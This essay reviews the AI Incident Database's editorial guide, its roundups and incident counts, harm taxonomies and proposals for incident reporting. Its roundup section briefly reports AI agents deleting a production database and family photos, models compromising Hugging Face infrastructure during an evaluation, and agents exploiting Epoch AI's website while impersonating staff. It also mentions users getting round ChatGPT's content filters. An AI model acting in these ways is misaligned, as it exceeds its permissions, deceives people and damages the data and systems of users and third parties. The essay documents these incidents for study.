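Atherton and McGregor use a law firm's bankruptcy motion as an example in several parts of the guide. The finished entry is *Incident 1558* in the AI Incident Database. On April 9, 2026, the prominent Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. An opposing firm found errors in the motion. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that the firm wrote to the judge on April 18 to apologise for "inaccurate citations and other errors", some of which AI had produced.

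The editor first needs a baseline report, the source that establishes the event. Atherton and McGregor prefer a primary document that the public can open and understand. If several sources are equally good, they choose the earliest one without a paywall. The record has news stories from Reuters, the New York Times and the Guardian, and its editor's note links to a court document from April 18, the date of the apology.

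The record dates the incident April 9 because filing the motion was the harmful event. The OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), an entry in a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news, is dated April 21, when the story reached the press. A researcher studying how quickly such errors come to light would need the earlier date.

A title should be in the past tense, state the harm concretely and make sense to a reader who has not seen the news. The guide's example title names the case and states without qualification that the motion contained AI-generated legal errors. The live title in the AI Incident Database drops the case name and adds "Reportedly": "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors". The example follows the guide's own rule more closely, since the firm had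 admitted the errors and nobody disputed that it had filed the motion.

The live description has three sentences and about 420 characters, close to the recommended 500. It covers the motion, the firm's admission that it had not followed its own AI policies, and the firm's response. It leaves out who was harmed and how, details the guide calls for, so readers have to work them out from the tags.

The firm had not named the tool, so the editors listed the developer as "Generative AI developers". The guide warns against inferring the developer from a law firm's list of clients. The editors listed the deployers as the firm, "Law firms", "Lawyers" and Andrew Dietderich, who signed the apology. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) describes him as co-head of the firm's restructuring group. The guide allows editors to tag a lawyer who signs and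 files a defective brief, but signing an apology is not evidence that Dietderich used the software himself. A short note explaining why the editors listed him would have helped.

The record lists the harmed parties as the bankruptcy court, the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, clients of lawyers, insolvency practitioners, court-appointed liquidators and the parties in the case. The guide pairs specific tags with general ones so that a user can find both this case and others like it. For the parties in the case, it recommends adding "Parties to legal proceedings". The record lacks this tag, so a search for it would miss this case, which is one of the guide's main examples.

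Under "System," the record lists the firm's AI-assisted drafting workflow and two general classes, legal drafting systems and generative AI systems. The guide's broad definition of an AI system helps here because the firm's citation checks also failed.

### Naming people who were harmed

For private individuals, Atherton and McGregor ask editors to tag the group first and a named person only if the name makes the record materially better. If a local paper names an elderly scam victim, the tag should be "elderly scam victims". Editors can name a politician impersonated in a deepfake, or a plaintiff or whistleblower who has chosen to speak publicly. When a source might identify a child or another vulnerable person, the editor should stop and consult the detailed rules.

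This gives people limited protection, because editors must also preserve the complete substantive text of each source, including any names. The Dutch record tags only "Dutch families", for example, but the student's name appears in the first line of the attached Politico story. Under the guide, researchers should not identify private individuals just because their names appear in the archive, but this depends on the researchers' goodwill.

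### Checking work done with AI

Under the guide, editors may use AI to find and draft material, but they must confirm that a source describes something as AI-generated, not merely as altered, suspected or flagged by an unreliable detector. They must search the database themselves even if an AI tool finds no record of an event. They must also keep their own inferences separate from what the source reports, and reread the finished title and description against the baseline report. When they convert a web page or PDF into plain text, they may remove advertisements and menus but must not let software paraphrase the story.

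Atherton and McGregor's example of how to clean up a link uses an address with a tracking tag from ChatGPT, which suggests that the editors had their own habits in mind.

The database applies a risk classification from MIT automatically, and according to the page for the Dutch scandal, no person has corrected the result. In the earlier copy of the Zelenska record, the video was classified as false or misleading information. In the current version, it is under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. The new label fits better, but because labels can change, researchers who rely on these categories should record when they downloaded the data.

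### Allegations without rulings

Atherton and McGregor write that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", so an incident record is not a finding that a company broke the law or that its system was defective. A handful of editors working from public sources could hardly judge every claim. As a result, an admitted error and a contested accusation can have the same kind of incident number and the same kind of list of developers, deployers and harmed parties. The word "Alleged" appears above that list on every record, including the law firm's, so it doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Researchers have to read the attached reports to find out.

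It is also unknown how much a record depends on who edits it. Paeth and colleagues did not test whether two editors would choose the same date, boundary and tags. Their closest evidence is from annotators who classified finished incident records under the CSET taxonomy. Better definitions and examples reduced the annotators' disagreements but did not remove them, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. Writing a record from raw sources probably leaves more room for disagreement, since the editor also has to decide where the event begins and ends. The Collaborative could test this by giving two editors the same reports and comparing their records.

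## What the editors, board members and contributors have published about AI harm

The editors' most regular publication is the roundup, which was a short newsletter under Schwartz and Lam. The January issue of *AI Incident Roundup* (Schwartz and Lam, 2023) was a six-minute read, with an icon beside each incident involving ChatGPT or another large language model. In the March issue, they picked out two trends. One was deepfakes, such as one that high school students created of a principal making racist threats. The other was privacy enforcement, including Italy's ban on ChatGPT.

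### Two early surveys

Lam also wrote a longer article about ChatGPT, after a rush of submissions in January 2023. Lam (2023), in *ChatGPT Incidents and Issues*, sorted the cases into six kinds:

- Students cheated on assignments and exams.
- People with little coding skill used the chatbot to write malicious software.
- Users got round its content filters.
- Workers in Kenya labelled disturbing text for those filters, for low pay and at a psychological cost.
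- The chatbot invented citations, some with convincing web addresses at real publishers.
- Poor answers and bug reports swamped the human reviewers at two websites, which then banned them.

Lam did not estimate how common these were. The article is now most useful as a record of what the editors accepted at the time. Users had tricked ChatGPT into giving instructions for murder and bomb-making, but nobody knew whether anyone had followed them, so the damage Lam could identify was to OpenAI's reputation. Editors using the 2026 guide would probably file those answers as issues. The Kenyan case would also be doubtful, because the harm came from the work of building the system.

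Atherton's *Deepfakes and Child Safety* (January 2024) surveys the previous year's cases of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It separates deepfakes of real children from realistic images of children who do not exist. A South Korean court tried a man who had generated 360 images of the second kind, and it accepted the prosecutors' argument that the law also covers "virtual humans". The other two court cases involved real children. A Quebec judge sentenced a man to more than three years in prison for making at least seven deepfake videos, and evidence at a North Carolina trial showed that a child psychiatrist had used a web application to make ordinary photographs of minors explicit.

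Atherton noticed a different kind of case alongside these prosecutions, in which fake nude images of girls spread through their own communities. This had happened in Almendralejo in Spain and at high schools in New Jersey and Washington State. Such cases have continued, and Atherton cited seven more involving schools or pupils in his *AI Incident Roundup* of February 2026.

The legal half of the article is out of date. Atherton called the law's response "reactive and piecemeal" and described four state laws, from California, Florida, Illinois and Virginia. The United States had no overarching federal law at the time, but Congress has since passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Atherton's August 2026 *AI Incident Roundup* includes two cases brought under it. He chose the article's examples from news and court reports and gave no figures to support his opening statement that this material had increased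 in 2023.

### The roundups of 2026

Atherton's recent roundups group new incidents by theme. In the February roundup, which surveyed 108 additions, Atherton also argued that deepfake fraud is "a default business model". In the typical scheme, a fake video shows a politician, newsreader or celebrity endorsing an investment, a social network carries it to a large audience, and the viewers who respond end up transferring money. The video only has to be believable until the victim sends the money. These videos are cheap to make, and scammers can adjust them according to what draws clicks.

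He called the pattern "industrialized plausibility" and argued that it, not "superintelligence", was the dominant threat. The Guardian journalist Aisha Down drew on the analysis that month in an article on deepfake fraud, as Atherton noted in his *AI Incident Roundup* of May 2026.

The records support part of this argument well. The same scheme appears in Thailand, Greece, Malta and Canada, and one set of fake advertisements reportedly took 500 million kronor from 5,000 people in Sweden. It is harder to show that fraud is the dominant threat. Reporters can easily find scams on public platforms because victims complain and celebrities issue warnings, but a company whose AI system fails internally may tell nobody.

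In May, Atherton reported an "uptick" in failures by AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. One agent had reportedly deleted a company's production database while working on a test version, and another had deleted 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. The August list includes OpenAI models that reportedly compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In mid-November, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database home page, number 1828, was about a safety-testing firm's agents, which had tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI and had impersonated its staff.

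The May and August roundups give counts for each theme. Their headings differ slightly, and the row for agents and cybersecurity below combines two groups from May.

| Theme | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 10 | 19 |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
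| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Sexual images | 11 | 12 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Chatbots and personal harm | 9 | 11 |
| Policing and public institutions | 7 | 8 |
| Gambling and profiling (May); pricing, jobs and profiling (August) | 3 | 5 |
| All new incidents | 109 | 148 |

The third row shows that the invented citations in Lam's survey now appear in court filings, government policy papers and a consultancy's report.

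The agent row looks flat partly because several notable cases came to light in late July and Atherton processed them after the cut-off for the August roundup. He covered August to October in another roundup, posted on November 6.

### Why a rise in records is not a rise in the rate of harm

The database is growing faster. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported just over 60 new incidents for June and July 2025, about 30 a month. The next roundup covered 101 in three months, about 34 a month, and the rate reached 49 a month in May to July 2026. Based on the incident numbers, it was close to 60 a month from August to October.

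The number of new records is the product of how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, what share of the harm public sources report, and what share of those reports the editors find and enter. Only the second factor is a rate of harm, so the total can double if an editor searches twice as thoroughly, even when the other factors stay the same.

In the summer of 2026, reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to read the local press more closely and then look further back for incidents that foreign outlets had missed. Of the 25 political records in the August roundup, 14 concern Kosovo. Without them, the category would have fallen from 16 records in the spring to 11.

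The jump in physical systems is similar. Only four of those 18 records date from May to July 2026, and one is about an earthquake warning that failed in Turkey in 2023. Fewer than 60 of the 148 events in the whole batch date from those three months. Atherton warned readers that such clusters "partly reflect what was researched and processed".

Atherton and McGregor warn in the 2026 guide that coverage depends on language, press freedom, access to legal records, disclosure by institutions and the time editors have. They expect wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language news to be overrepresented. His search of the Kosovan press corrects some of that bias, but it also makes Kosovo look worse than neighbouring countries whose newspapers nobody has searched as closely.

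In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reported that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Atherton told TIME that the rise was due in part to greater media scrutiny. He also defended the database's use of news reports, saying that news is still one of the best public sources on AI harm.

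To turn a count of incidents into a rate, a researcher needs a measure of how much people were exposed to the system. The August list has seven records about Waymo's robotaxis and three about those of its rival Zoox. Waymo's could still be safer if they drove far more miles, but the database does not record mileage. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a measure of exposure and account for the bias in coverage.

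The OECD's incident monitor offers a partial substitute. It shows AI incidents receiving more media attention but making up a shrinking share of all news about AI. This suggests that overall growth in AI coverage could explain much of the increase in incident reports. The falling share does not show whether AI became safer, because the volume of news about AI is a poor guide to how much people use it.

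Outside analyses that use the same records cannot settle the matter. MIT used a language model to classify every incident in the database and found that the share involving fraud and manipulation rose each year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voice or images account for about half of reported incidents. These findings match Atherton's, but they depend on his sources and his choice of where to search. The labels are also open to doubt. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers to test whether models could classify incidents as consistently as people.

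The database's counts for recent years are the least complete, because editors keep adding old events. Our World in Data republishes the yearly totals in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* and warns that figures for past years change. A drop in the latest year may mean only that the editors have not yet added all of its incidents.

At the NIST workshop in May 2026, McGregor proposed "nowcasting" measures, which estimate the present level of something from incomplete data. His slides also introduced a project to monitor AI incidents the way public health bodies monitor disease. The comparison is sensible because epidemiologists have long worked with cases that arrive late or never reach a doctor, but a good estimate would still need an independent measure of how many incidents the press misses.

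### Classifying harms and their causes

Two groups of contributors labelled incident records in detail to try to get more information from them. Mia Hoffmann and the board member Heather Frase designed the harm framework behind the CSET taxonomy. It distinguishes tangible harm, which an observer can verify, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy. It also distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that might happen.

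This lets a researcher study injuries separately from violations of rights. Annotators still have to use judgment, especially about intangible harm. CSET used the database's incidents again in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of how the use of AI leads to harm in practice.

Nikiforos Pittaras, working with McGregor, developed a taxonomy of why AI systems fail. It records a system's goal, the AI methods it used and the technical failures behind the incident. News stories seldom explain any of this, so annotators often have to infer it. The taxonomy marks potential causes separately from known ones, so researchers can choose to use only the known ones.

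Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents. By 2024, annotators had classified 214 of them under the CSET taxonomy and 188 under Pittaras's, little more than a quarter of the collection in each case. The collection has since more than doubled.

*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes human labelling of system goals as "time consuming and speculative" and presents an automated alternative. Anastassia Kornilova is director of machine learning at Trustible, the sponsor that developed the method. The article carries a note that Trustible did not pay for it.

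The method is for a company that wants to know which past incidents are relevant to an AI system it plans to use. Searching by product name works badly. A popular model has incidents from many unrelated uses, while the most instructive case may involve a different model altogether. Trustible compares intended uses instead:

1. A language model reads an incident and writes a plausible statement of the system's purpose, as someone might have written it before the system went into use.
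2. The company's own description of its planned system is cut down to a similar statement, without details of data handling or approvals.
3. Software converts both statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close they are.

A company planning to use one coding assistant could then find an incident in which a different assistant produced unlicensed code. It would not have to reveal how its system works, which firms often keep confidential.

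Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may misstate a system's purpose, and that finding no match does not mean there is no risk. The article explains how the method works but gives no figures for how often the matches are useful. The method is still a good use of an uneven archive, because a company can learn of a hazard from one relevant case even if nobody knows how common the hazard is.

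### Work outside the database

Atherton's largest project outside the database is the NIST glossary *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, which NIST hosts in an online resource centre. It is meant to give people who work on responsible AI a shared vocabulary. Engineers, lawyers and regulators can use words such as "bias" or "risk" in different senses, so readers in one profession may misunderstand an incident report written in another.

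He also co-wrote *AI incident response plans: Not just for security anymore* in 2023. Security teams have long kept response plans that set out in advance who will act if there is a break-in. The article's title implies that such plans should also cover AI failures that involve no attacker, such as a discriminatory hiring tool.

### Asking companies to report

Better labels cannot supply facts missing from the sources, and this problem is worst for AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that reporting based on public data leaves out an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces as it works) and its browsing history. An investigator may need both to explain what the agent did, but usually only the developer or the user has them, and they can contain sensitive information.

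Frase had already addressed how to obtain such information in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which she and Ren Bin Lee Dixon published through CSET in March 2024. They looked at reporting systems in other fields and proposed combining three channels: mandatory reporting, in which organisations must report certain incidents by law; voluntary reporting by people who know of other incidents; and citizen reporting by members of the public, journalists and watchdogs. The AI Incident Database belongs to the third channel.

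Each channel would cover some of what the others miss. A legal duty to report can produce internal records that no journalist will see, but only for the incidents the law covers, and a company may be slow to recognise its own failure. Citizen reports can catch harms that the company overlooked or preferred not to mention. However, someone has to merge reports of the same event from all three channels, which is much easier if they use the same fields. Dixon and Frase followed up in January 2025 with a paper on what a mandatory report should contain.

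Governments have adopted parts of the idea. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also give the public a way to report them. In slides from May 2026, McGregor still listed common data fields and incident management standards among the topics to work on.

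The California law also covers far fewer kinds of events than the database. It deals with severe ones, such as a death or injury that results from a model being stolen or its developer losing control of it. It does not cover deepfake investment scams or false citations in court filings, so Atherton will still have to find those in the news.
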